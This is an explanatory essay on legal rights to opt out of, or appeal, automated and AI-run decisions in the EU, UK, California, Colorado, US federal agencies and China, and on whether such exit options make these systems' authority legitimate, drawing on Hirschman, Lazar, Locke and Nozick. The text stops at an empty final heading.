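# The right to opt out of AI-run systems and whether it makes their authority legitimate

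## What it means to leave an AI-run system

A right to opt out of an AI-run system lets people refuse to have software decide their case, or leave the service that uses the software. Governments and companies now let software wholly or largely decide who gets a loan, a welfare payment or a job interview. An institution that works this way is an AI-administered system, whether it uses a large neural network or a much older kind of statistical score. Several legal systems give people some way to refuse these decisions, but people disagree about how that option affects everyone else. Some think it helps make the system's power legitimate, since those who stay could have left. Others think it gives the system legitimacy it hasn't earned and removes the people most likely to demand reform.

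### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in court papers, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells such assessments. These facts come from *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Her credit score was actually good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment.

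If someone had told CK that she was free to opt out, they could have meant at least five different things, which would have left her in very different positions.

The usual terms for sorting them come from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a study of what people do when a firm, an organisation or a state lets them down. Exit is leaving a service or institution, or refusing part of it, instead of trying to change it. Voice is trying to change it, by complaint, appeal, protest, litigation or vote. The historian Jeremy Adelman gives examples in *Listen Closely*, an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary. A driver who gives up on Chevrolet and buys a Ford has used exit, and one who complains to the sales rep has used voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people stay, and sometimes speak up, when they could leave. Adelman thinks it is the weakest of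 the three ideas, "more like a default setting" than an active option. Few people feel much attachment to a credit agency, but where loyalty does exist, an outsider can't distinguish people who stay because of it from people who stay because they have nowhere else to go. This is a problem for anyone who treats staying as a sign of agreement.

### Five things called opting out

The plainest form of exit is to leave an institution altogether, which for CK would have meant doing without the phone contract. This fits her case badly because the operator had already turned her away, so she had little to leave. A right of exit protects people who want to leave an institution, but institutions often use scoring software to keep people from getting in. Giving up on the phone contract also would not have removed CK from Dun & Bradstreet's files.

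She could also have moved to a rival operator, but that helps only if the rival decides differently, and it may well buy the same score. IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* describes a man in Germany who could not get a new rental contract or insurance because of his score at SCHUFA, a credit agency that collects data from more than 10,000 companies. A court in Bremen awarded him €1,000 in damages. Until then, he could have gone from landlord to landlord and been judged by the same score each time. *Effective Voice* (2020) describes a related problem on online platforms, where a user who quits one community in disgust may do the platform a net service because the company can add the departure to the profile it uses for advertising. In both settings, a person can leave the landlord or community they deal with directly and remain in the system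 that scores or profiles them.

CK could instead have asked the same company to have an employee, rather than the score, decide her application. This would be a partial exit, because she would refuse the software but keep the service. It depends on the company having a human alternative, meaning a route to the same decision in which a person decides. She would also have to know in time that she needed one, and she couldn't know that if the company decided within a minute without telling her the decision was automated. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, a post on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, describes a consumer who applied online to an Austrian energy supplier. The supplier confirmed the application, then rejected it within about a minute. Austria's data protection authority reconstructed the process, found that no human was involved, and reprimanded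 the supplier for saying too little about its use of automated decisions.

Another way to leave is to withdraw one's data. For CK, this would have meant telling the operator or the agency to stop using information about her. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, doubts that people can do this thoroughly. Someone may turn off location tracking on social media, but rideshare apps keep it on, and companies can get the missing data from them. Someone who gives up the smartphone altogether loses contact with his or her community. Withdrawing credit data creates a further problem, because a lender may refuse an applicant solely because the file is empty. Still, the consumer in the energy case did get something close to a withdrawal. The authority barred KSV1870, the agency behind the score, from using that person's data to calculate scores for automated decisions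 without consent. This took a formal complaint, so exit depended on voice in this case.

CK appealed to the data protection authority, and the dispute moved into the courts. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken European data protection law by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The court in charge of enforcing that decision then asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice. In February 2025 the CJEU answered that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that she can understand which of her data it used and how, and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough.

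An appeal is voice by Hirschman's definitions, though people often class it with the opt-outs because both can bring in a human being. After the software has decided, the person appealing stays in the system and asks the institution that made the decision, or a body with power over that institution, to change something. CK's case also had an effect that changing phone companies could not have had, because the ruling binds other national courts that face a similar issue. CK herself gained only a right to an explanation, which she would then have to use in further argument, and did not get a phone contract.

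An appeal may also leave the decision to software. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) concludes that if people can contest a decision without also invoking their right to human intervention, the company could issue a new decision with no human involved. The narrower term "human appeal" therefore refers to review by a person with the power to change the result. That person may work for the body that made the decision, or may sit on a tribunal or in an ombudsman's office. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) calls the second arrangement external review. An outside reviewer is presumably harder for the company to pressure. With either kind of reviewer, the complainant remains within the AI-run system.

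### Three forms of a right to a human decision

Lawmakers and ethicists tend to discuss these matters as a right to a human decision. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), distinguishes three forms of this right, using a housing loan as an example. Under a right to contest, the software refuses the loan and the applicant can take the refusal to a human reviewer. Under a right to opt out, she can tell the bank beforehand that she wants a person to decide, and the software handles everyone who does not ask for this. The third form excludes machines from that kind of decision entirely, so a person decides every application, even those from people who would have preferred the software.

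The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, draws the same distinction between a ban, an opt-out and a right of appeal. He traces the idea to a 1978 French law and finds that its content is still unsettled, because laws differ over which decisions they cover, how much a human must do, and which of the three forms they adopt.

The choice of form matters a good deal for the argument about legitimacy. Only the right to opt out in advance is exit, while a right to contest is voice. A ban is neither, because the political community makes it for everyone, so there are no individual choices that could later be cited as agreement. A company that defends its scoring system on the ground that people are free to refuse it therefore needs the opt-out, because a law that provides only an appeal does not support that defence.

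All three forms assume that people can tell human decisions from machine decisions. The ICML paper suggests that this may not always be possible, and predicts that mixed human and AI decision-makers will blur the line further. For example, a loan officer who enters the answer suggested by a score on a screen still formally counts as a human decision-maker.

### Authority, legitimacy and perceived legitimacy

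Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, writes that algorithms that settle who gets credit and who gets a job interview have begun to work "less like technical instruments and more like institutions". That is a reason to apply the language of political philosophy even to a phone contract. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return, and argues that such power needs justifying wherever it occurs. He holds states to the most demanding standards, but thinks the standards have some force for anyone who governs others when the stakes are comparably high.

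Lazar thinks we should ask what power is for, how its holders use it, and whether they have the right to hold it. The last question is about authority, which is the right to govern others, as distinct from the ability to do so. He grounds that right in democratic authorisation when the power is governing power. The question of how power is used is about whether it has limits, whether it follows clear rules that people can know in advance and that treat like cases alike, and whether people can challenge decisions and hold the powerful to account. Lazar uses the word "legitimacy" only for this proper use of power. The debate over opt-outs needs a wider sense, in which power is morally legitimate when it is both rightfully held and properly used. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that power is rightful, whether or not it is.

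A Finnish case shows that a company can have authority but use it improperly, and can seem legitimate when it is not. In July 2015 the company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man who was trying to buy building materials online. In April 2018 a national tribunal ordered it to stop using the statistical method behind the refusal, as AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* recounts. The score had used gender, age, language and place of residence but not the man's own finances, according to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*, and the tribunal backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000. Nobody disputed that a lender may decide whom to lend to, so the company had authority in that limited sense, but it used its power improperly. A customer who assumed that his refusal reflected his income and debts would have wrongly thought it fair,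 and the lender would have had only perceived legitimacy. In April 2026 Finland's financial supervisor, in FIN-FSA's *Supervision release 8 April 2026* (2026), found that some credit institutions had still not assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models were lawful under equality legislation.

Lazar imagines a town that agrees to deputise 100 special litter constables and lets a computer pick them at random, in secret, without keeping a record. The next morning, a constable tells you to pick up some litter. The instruction may be sensible and the constable polite, but neither you nor anyone nearby can establish that this person has a right to give you orders. Lazar concludes that the town has not given the constables any authority. If a passer-by took the constable at his word, the constable would again have only perceived legitimacy.

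### The charge of legitimacy laundering

Legitimacy laundering is making power look rightful by pointing to an exit option that does not justify it. For example, a critic might object that an automated score shut CK out of an ordinary service without an explanation, and the operator might reply that she was free to go elsewhere. If the other operators buy the same score, that reply does not justify the operator's power, but it may still satisfy a regulator, a journalist or perhaps CK herself.

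The charge applies to a particular system only if three conditions are met. Someone must offer the exit as a reason to accept the system's power, so a poor exit that nobody cites in the system's defence is not enough. The offer must also lead people to think better of the system than they otherwise would. Finally, the exit must fail to justify the power. The charge can apply without bad faith, since a company may sincerely believe that its customers are free to leave.

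Most of the dispute is about how a right to leave can fail to make an operator's authority legitimate, and critics raise two different objections. Some point to practical defects. People may lose too much money, time, quality or opportunity by leaving, or may not know that they can leave. Better design could in principle fix these defects. Other critics hold that no exit, however easy, could give an operator the right to govern the people who remain. Lazar's account leans this way, because a right to leave is neither democratic authorisation nor one of his conditions on the proper use of power. Someone who believes in tacit consent, which is agreement inferred from conduct such as staying when one could leave, will accept the practical objection but reject the second.

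Critics who say that an opt-out launders a system's authority often also say that it removes the people who would have pressed for reform, a danger Hirschman saw in exit generally. These are separate claims, since an opt-out could do either without the other. The philosopher Luciano Floridi makes a similar complaint about non-binding international rules for AI, which he thinks can create a false sense of security and so reduce the political pressure for real regulation. Opt-outs might reduce pressure in the same way, but Floridi is not writing about them and does not measure whether they do.

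Part of the disagreement is moral, and data can't settle it. The rest depends on three questions of fact. The first is who leaves. If only people with money, time and good information can use an exit, the fact that others stayed is weak evidence that they agreed to anything. The second is whether leaving weakens protest. CK took a dispute over a €10 contract to Europe's highest court, and she might not have done so if she could easily have avoided the score. But a company may also listen to its customers sooner if it knows they can leave. The third is whether the human alternative is any good. An applicant who avoids the score may wait longer for an employee who is no fairer, or who is looking at the same score.

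## What opt-out rights the law now gives

Few laws let people tell an institution in advance that they want a person rather than software to decide their case. California will give people this right from January 2027, though businesses can offer an appeal instead. The European Union forbids many fully automated decisions, while the United Kingdom allows most and lets people ask for human review afterwards.

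### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied to companies and public bodies since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refused welfare payment has legal effects. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a similarly significant effect, so the article also covers decisions by private companies.

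There are three exceptions. An institution may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. The consent exception is an opt-in rather than an opt-out, because someone who does nothing keeps the protection. An institution may use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, in an automated decision only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

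An institution that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view, and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards. Germany's Fiscal Code, for example, lets tax offices issue fully automated assessments, but the file goes to an official if the taxpayer fills in a field of the return reserved for additional information. In effect, taxpayers can opt out in advance by writing a sentence or two.

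### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023 the CJEU ruled on what counts as a decision, in case C-634/21, which involved the German credit agency SCHUFA. The applicant, called OQ in the court papers, was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind the score and delete entries OQ thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

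If the Court had accepted this, Article 22 would have done little to restrict credit scoring. It would not have covered the agency, which made no decision, and the lender could have avoided it by having an employee sign the refusal. OQ would also have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court prevented this by holding that the agency's calculation is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every instance.

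Article 22 can therefore apply even when an employee takes the final step. But the judgment leaves open how strongly a lender has to rely on the score for the rule to apply. A bank that weighs the score alongside income and existing debts may well fall outside it, and applicants can't easily find out how much the score counted.

### A prohibition, or a right that people must invoke

Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a right, but the EU's data protection authorities read it as a prohibition in guidance they adopted in 2018. The CJEU did the same in the SCHUFA judgment, where it described a prohibition in principle that nobody has to invoke individually. On this reading, a bank may not automate its refusals at all unless one of the exceptions applies. The article would be an opt-out if it worked like many other GDPR rights, such as the right to have data erased, which take effect only when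 someone uses them. The bank could then automate its refusals until a customer objected.

Suppose a lender without any valid exception automates 1,000 refusals, and ten of the applicants object. If Article 22 is a right to invoke, the lender has a duty only to those ten and may let the other 990 refusals stand. If it is a prohibition, the lender has broken the law 1,000 times, and a regulator can act on behalf of all 1,000 applicants. The 990 probably include people who never learned that software had decided their case and people who knew but had no time to pursue it, and these people gain most from a prohibition.

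Under the opt-out reading, a lender could also describe the 990 customers who stayed silent as having accepted the software. Under the prohibition reading, their silence has no legal meaning, and the lender has to justify the automation by one of the three exceptions. The readings differ less in practice, because regulators learn of many breaches from complaints. CK, for example, had to complain before anyone examined her case.

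If Article 22 is a prohibition, it contains no general opt-out. It bans the decisions it covers unless an exception applies, in which case people mostly get a right to contest the decision. A company that cites Article 22 as proof that its customers can simply refuse the software therefore misdescribes the law.

### The Commission's proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data. The proposed text no longer refers to a right, and instead allows a decision with significant effects to rest solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three exceptions applies. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. As written, the new text would still rule out such decisions outside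 the three exceptions, so this change may weaken protection less than EDRi fears.

The change to the contract exception looks more serious. Under the Commission's text, a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". At present, a lender that relies on this exception has to explain why automation is necessary when its staff could assess the applications. Under the proposal, the availability of staff would no longer count against the lender. Loans, tenancies and phone subscriptions are all contracts, so the wider exception could allow much of what the rule now forbids.

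The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted the first change and accepted much of the second. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council compromise that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a later text that keeps both the prohibition and "the rights-based nature" of the article. But that text also includes a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles and guide courts in reading them. Under the recital, a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only possible way of making it, which makes the prohibition's widest exception easier to use.

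Requests under the GDPR are free unless they are manifestly unfounded or excessive. In another part of the package, the Commission wanted to let companies also charge for, or refuse, access requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". People use access requests to find out whether a company has scored them, and a company might argue that someone in CK's position really wanted a phone contract. The presidency of the Council of the EU preferred a narrower test in the June draft of the Council's negotiating mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Under that test, the company has to demonstrate an abusive intention.

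The governments settled their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament can start once Parliament has its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) expects that to happen in February. A joint draft report by two parliamentary committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Article 22 applies as it stands until the institutions agree on a text.

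### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. Article 22 let organisations make significant decisions by software alone only under one of three exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make most such decisions by software alone if they have an ordinary legal basis for using the data and supply certain safeguards.

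Under Article 22A, a decision is significant if it has legal or similarly significant effects, as in the EU, and solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

Article 22B still prohibits decisions that use sensitive data unless the person has given explicit consent, or there is a contractual or legal ground combined with a substantial public interest. For all other decisions, Article 22C requires safeguards. The organisation has to inform people about decisions made about them, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they ask for it, and let them contest the result. Article 22D allows the government to specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human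 involvement, so ministers can change which decisions the rules cover without a new act of Parliament.

A British phone operator could therefore lawfully refuse someone like CK by software alone. She would be entitled to be told of the decision and to have a person review it, but she could not insist that a person make it in the first place. In this respect, Britain has replaced a ban that had exceptions with a right to contest decisions. Article 21 still gives people a more general right to object to the use of their data, which could serve as a partial opt-out when an organisation relies on its own legitimate interests to justify that use. However, the organisation can continue if it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests.

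Because the law gives people no choice at the outset, any defence of these decisions has to rest on the quality of the information and the review. People must also now act to protect themselves. A prohibition would have protected them without any action, but now a person who misses the notice or doesn't understand it loses that protection.

### California's opt-out

California has a genuine opt-out. From 1 January 2027, section 7221 of the *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations*, issued by the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), requires a business to let people opt out of the use of automated decisionmaking technology for a significant decision about them.

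The rules apply to businesses, which excludes government bodies and many non-profit organisations, so a Californian can use them against a bank but not against a welfare office. They also cover only a closed list of significant decisions: those about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and contract work, and healthcare. Advertising is excluded. CK's phone subscription would probably not be covered unless the operator had sold her a handset in instalments, since instalment plans count as a financial service. The European test of a similarly significant effect is vaguer, but a court can interpret it to cover a case the drafters did not foresee.

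The procedure is simple for the consumer. Before using the software, the business must give a prominent notice, name the specific decision, explain how to opt out, and describe how it will decide the cases of people who do. It must offer at least two ways to opt out, one of which must match the way it usually deals with customers. A cookie banner doesn't count. The business cannot require people to create an account or formally verify their identity, and it may not retaliate against them. After someone opts out, it must generally wait 12 months before asking them to reconsider.

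Opting out still has drawbacks. People have to opt out with each business separately, because the browser signal that California recognises for refusing the sale of personal data does not cover automated decisions. They can authorise someone else to submit requests for them, which might eventually let a consumer group submit requests in bulk. Section 7221 also sets no standard for how fast or how good the human alternative must be. The ban on retaliation presumably stops a business from punishing people who opt out, but it is less clear that it would stop a business from employing too few people to handle their applications.

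If someone opts out before the software has started on their case, the business must not use the software on it. If the request comes later, the business has up to 15 business days to stop using that person's data in the system, and must pass the instruction on to its suppliers. Nothing in the section requires the business to reconsider a decision it has already made, so a tenant who opts out after being refused a flat only keeps the software away from future applications.

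### The appeal that can replace the opt-out

A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, must analyse it together with other relevant information, and must consider whatever the person submits. The method of appeal must be easy and take few steps. The reviewer can be an employee of the same business, because the rules do not require independence.

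The business, not the customer, therefore chooses between exit (an opt-out) and voice (an appeal). Most businesses will probably prefer the appeal, because it arises only when someone challenges a decision that went against them. With an opt-out, they must maintain a second way of deciding for anyone who asks, including people the software would have accepted. The notice must tell people which of the two they have.

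For some consumers, the right to appeal will be more useful than the right to opt out. An appeal comes with a specific duty to consider their evidence, and it can undo a decision, which a late opt-out cannot. It also lets them try the software first and object only if the decision goes against them. But it doesn't help people who object in principle to a machine judging their character, because the machine has already judged them by the time they can appeal.

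Under two further exceptions, which concern work and education, a business need not offer an opt-out or an appeal. Both apply only if the software "works for the business's purpose" and does not unlawfully discriminate. The first covers hiring and admission, provided the business uses the software solely to assess how well applicants would perform. The second covers allocating work and setting pay.

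A warehouse worker may have no way to refuse the program that assigns her shifts and calculates her bonus. If her employer used software to demote or dismiss her, it would owe her an opt-out or an appeal, because the exceptions do not cover those decisions. A job applicant rejected by a program is in a weaker position than the worker in either case. The notice must name the exception the employer relies on, but section 7221 does not require the employer to show the applicant evidence that the program works. She could dispute the exemption only if she suspected a fault, and rejected applicants seldom see enough to suspect one.

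These exceptions fit poorly with the case for a right to leave. Someone who depends on an employer for a living usually finds it harder to walk away than a shopper does, and so has more need of a way to refuse the software while keeping the job. The regulators may have thought that employers with thousands of applications could not manage without automated screening, but the exceptions still leave large gaps in the opt-out where leaving is hardest.

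### How a human reviewer takes a system out of scope

All of these rights depend on how the law defines automated decisionmaking technology. Software qualifies only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It substantially replaces human decision-making when the business uses its output to decide "without human involvement". For human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

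A loan applicant's right to opt out can depend on how the loan officer uses a recommended answer on her screen, even though the applicant can't see the difference. If she copies the answer into the form, her involvement does not meet the test, so the rules cover the system and the applicant is entitled to a notice and to an opt-out or an appeal. If she understands the score, looks at the file, and could overrule the recommendation, the rules do not cover the system. The applicant then has no opt-out under section 7221, even if the officer has agreed with the score in every case for a year.

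An earlier draft of the definition also covered software that substantially facilitates a human decision. The CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* records public objections to dropping that provision, along with the agency's replies. Some commenters wrote that businesses could now use influential systems without oversight by adding minimal human involvement, and that businesses had already avoided New York City's law on automated hiring tools this way. Others pointed to automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a computer's suggestion. They asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources, as well as authority.

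The agency declined to change the text. It answered that the definition sets a performance standard, that a business cannot exempt itself from the rules by self-certifying, and that analysing an output already includes spending the necessary time on it. This is a fair reading, and under it a reviewer who spends a few seconds on each case should fail the test. But such failures are hard to detect, because the business makes the first assessment of its own reviewers, and if it concludes that they pass, it sends no notice that might prompt a customer to ask questions.

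Several business commenters found the test too vague, and some wanted reviewers to look only at necessary information, arguing that nobody can review everything relevant. The CPPA kept the word "relevant" but added that it does not expect a reviewer to examine all information. Other commenters welcomed the narrower definition because it concentrates the rules on software that acts without a human check. That aim is sensible if the checks are real, since a company that has competent people review every case arguably already provides what an opt-out is supposed to secure.

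The agency also removed the term "artificial intelligence" from the draft. One commenter feared that companies would then call their systems AI and claim to be exempt. The agency replied that the rules cover any technology that does what the definition describes. A company therefore has the same duties whether it uses an old statistical score or a new AI agent to decide a loan.

California's rule differs sharply from the SCHUFA judgment, under which a score can itself be a decision in Europe if the lender relies on it strongly enough, even when a person at the bank has the final say. In California, the opt-out rules don't cover a system if a competent person has the final say, however much weight that person tends to give the score. A lender could therefore use the same software and staff in both places, and only its European customers would have protection against the automation.

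### What the largest companies must publish

Section 7102 of the CPPA regulations may eventually give this debate the data on opt-out requests that it badly lacks. It applies to businesses that buy, sell, share or otherwise handle the personal data of ten million or more consumers in a calendar year. These businesses must publish how many requests to opt out of automated decisions they received in the previous year, how many they complied with in whole or in part, and how many they denied. The figures are due by 1 July, in the privacy policy or on a page linked from it. The opt-out starts in January 2027, so the first figures for a full year should appear by July 2028.

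The counts will be less informative than they might have been, because they include requests to opt out and requests for access to information about the software but leave out appeals. A company that replaces the opt-out with an appeal could truthfully report hardly any opt-out requests while receiving thousands of appeals. A reader who did not know this might take the low number to mean that customers were content with the software.

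The section also does not require companies to publish how many people faced an automated decision, so readers cannot work out what share opted out. Five thousand opt-outs would be a quarter of 20,000 people but only 0.025% of 20 million. Companies do not have to record the income, age or language of those who opt out either, so readers cannot tell from the figures whether the right mainly serves people who already have time and money. Companies must report how long they take to answer several other kinds of request, but not opt-out requests.

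### Colorado's SB 26-189 and California's SB 947

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024 and has since replaced it with SB 26-189, which applies from January 2027. The new act covers technology that materially influences important decisions in areas such as employment, lending and housing. It gives people no right to refuse that technology in advance, but someone who receives an adverse decision can obtain an explanation, correct inaccurate personal data, and ask for a meaningful human review. The company has to provide the review only to the extent that doing so is commercially reasonable.

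Colorado's "materially influences" test is wider than California's, because a system can influence a decision that a person still makes. Colorado's law therefore covers more systems, but it gives people less power over them before the decision. The qualification about commercial reasonableness may prove important, because the people most in need of review may be applicants for small loans or low-paid jobs, and in those cases a company can most easily argue that an employee's time would cost more than the matter is worth.

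Colorado's general privacy act of 2021 had already given consumers a right to opt out of profiling used in significant decisions. The right does not cover people acting as employees or job applicants, because the act does not count them as consumers. Like California's exceptions for hiring and work allocation, this exclusion leaves out people for whom leaving is especially hard.

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, deals with employment directly and, unlike the privacy regulations, takes the form of a limited ban. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, so a person has to take part in the decision whether or not the worker asks. The law protects workers without requiring them to know about the software or risk annoying a manager by objecting to it.

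### American federal policy

In October 2022 the White House published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a statement of principles without legal force. One of its five principles, on human alternatives, was that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a person "where appropriate", and to reach someone who can fix a problem when a system fails. Whether an opt-out was appropriate would depend on people's reasonable expectations in the setting and on keeping services accessible, which left much of that judgment to the institution running the system.

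The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies operate, made part of that promise binding on agencies in March 2024. Its memorandum M-24-10 covered AI that affects people's rights or safety. For systems affecting rights, agencies had to provide a convenient and prominent way to opt out in favour of a human alternative, where practicable. They also had to offer human consideration and a remedy to people harmed by a decision, so federal policy for a time required both exit and voice.

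Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from AI that they used solely to detect or investigate fraud, security incidents or crimes. They could also waive the opt-out requirement if they showed that the human alternative would be less fair, or that providing it would impose undue hardship. The fairness waiver is unusual among the rules described here because it allows for cases where a human decision would be worse than an automated one. The fraud exception denied the choice to people whom a program had wrongly flagged, who may have had the strongest reason to want it.

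Agencies had until December 2024 to comply. In April 2025, OMB under the new administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which dropped the opt-out. Agencies that use what it calls high-impact AI must still provide human oversight, give affected people access to a timely human review, and let them appeal against negative effects where appropriate. They must also seek feedback from users. The federal right to opt out had been a working requirement for about four months, which was too short to find out who would have used it.

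### The laws side by side

The table compares the current rules in Europe and the United States and adds one from China. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, comes closer to a plain right of refusal than most of the others, at least in its wording.

| Law | Who can refuse or demand what | When | Main exceptions and costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | Everyone has protection from solely automated decisions with significant effects. Where an exception applies, people can generally demand human intervention and contest the result. | The prohibition applies from the start, and review follows the decision. | Contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Requests are normally free. |
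| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Anyone subject to a significant automated decision can demand human intervention and contest it. | After the decision | No general refusal in advance. A prohibition with exceptions remains for sensitive data. |
| California: privacy regulations, section 7221 | Consumers can opt out of automated decisions by businesses on finance, housing, education, work and healthcare. | Before or during processing, from 1 January 2027 | The business may offer an appeal instead. Some hiring, admission, work-allocation and pay decisions are exempt. There is no set standard for the human alternative. |
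| Colorado: SB 26-189 | People who receive an adverse decision can correct data and ask for human review. | After the decision, from January 2027 | No opt-out. Review only as far as commercially reasonable. |
| California: SB 947 | Workers have protection from discipline or dismissal by software alone and need not request it. | Before the employer acts | Limited to discipline and dismissal. |
| US federal agencies: M-25-21 | People affected by high-impact AI can seek human review and appeal. | After the decision | No opt-out. Appeals apply where appropriate, and agencies can waive requirements. |
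| China: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | People can demand an explanation and refuse a solely automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests. | The article sets no time. | Lesser decisions fall outside this right. The article sets no standard for the human alternative. |

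## The case that a right to leave makes authority legitimate

Defenders of a right to leave give two arguments that it can make authority legitimate. The argument from consent is that people who could leave an institution but choose to stay have agreed to its rules. The argument from discipline is that an institution treats people better when they can leave.

Either argument could succeed without the other. Suppose a lender never tells its customers that software sets their credit limits, and many leave when the limits are unreasonable. The lender is under pressure to improve the software, though no customer has agreed to its use. If the customers instead know all about the software, could easily move, and stay anyway, they have arguably agreed to its use, even if the lender never improves anything.

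The main texts are about countries, towns and religious communities. Applying them to AI-run services mostly goes beyond what their authors argued.

### The argument from consent

John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can put them under a government. To explain why people who had never promised anything should obey the law, he argued that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its highways has tacitly consented to its laws. They must obey those laws for as long as they own the land, lodge there or travel on the highways.

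The duty ends when the person gives up the land or leaves the territory. Someone who has consented only tacitly may then join another commonwealth or help found a new one on empty land. An express promise, by contrast, binds a person for life unless the government collapses or expels them. Locke also denied that tacit consent makes anyone a member of a society. A foreigner who lives quietly in a country for decades has a duty to obey its laws but does not become a citizen.

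Tacit consent therefore supports a modest kind of authority, over people who are using what a country offers and only while they use it. This arguably suits a bank or a phone company better than it suits a country, since a customer can close an account more easily than a subject can emigrate. With the conditions that later writers added, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody is born with a right to govern other adults, so authority over adults requires their consent.
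2. Adults who know an institution's rules, have a real chance to leave, and stay have consented to those rules.
3. The people under this institution know its rules, have a real chance to leave, and stay.
4. The institution therefore has authority over them for as long as they stay.

Locke's version of the second premise is looser because it doesn't require the traveller on the highway to know the laws. The philosopher Michael Otsuka, by contrast, holds that free and informed consent is both necessary and sufficient for legitimate political authority, according to Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004), a blog post on his book. Many liberals would deny that consent is sufficient, since they would call a theocracy with an Inquisition and a torture chamber illegitimate even if its subjects could leave. Otsuka, who isn't defending any actual regime, replies with a thought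 experiment in which people really can live elsewhere. He suggests that respect for their choices would then require us to accept even oppressive societies as legitimate.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains a more elaborate thought experiment. You imagine a world to live in, and everyone in it may leave for a world of their own imagining, where everyone has the same right. Nozick calls a world an "association" if all its inhabitants may leave and an "east-berlin" if some may not. The nearest real equivalent is a society with many communities that people can join if the members admit them and leave when they like. Such a community may restrict which books circulate or make everyone share their income equally because its members have contracted into these rules, although a state may not impose them on all its citizens.

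The political theorist Chandran Kukathas applies a similar idea to religious and cultural minorities. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2003), a review of his book *The Liberal Archipelago*, describes his image of a liberal society as a sea and its associations as islands, with people free to move between them. Each association makes its own rules, and those who won't comply leave or face exclusion. A group may therefore run itself illiberally, as long as its members can leave. Kukathas values this arrangement because it lets people live by their consciences, whether or not they chose their beliefs. The publisher's summary of the book adds that the jurisdictions compete and overlap, and that none ranks above the others. A person can belong to several at once, and so can leave one without giving up the rest.

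### Conscience and the refusal of machine judgment

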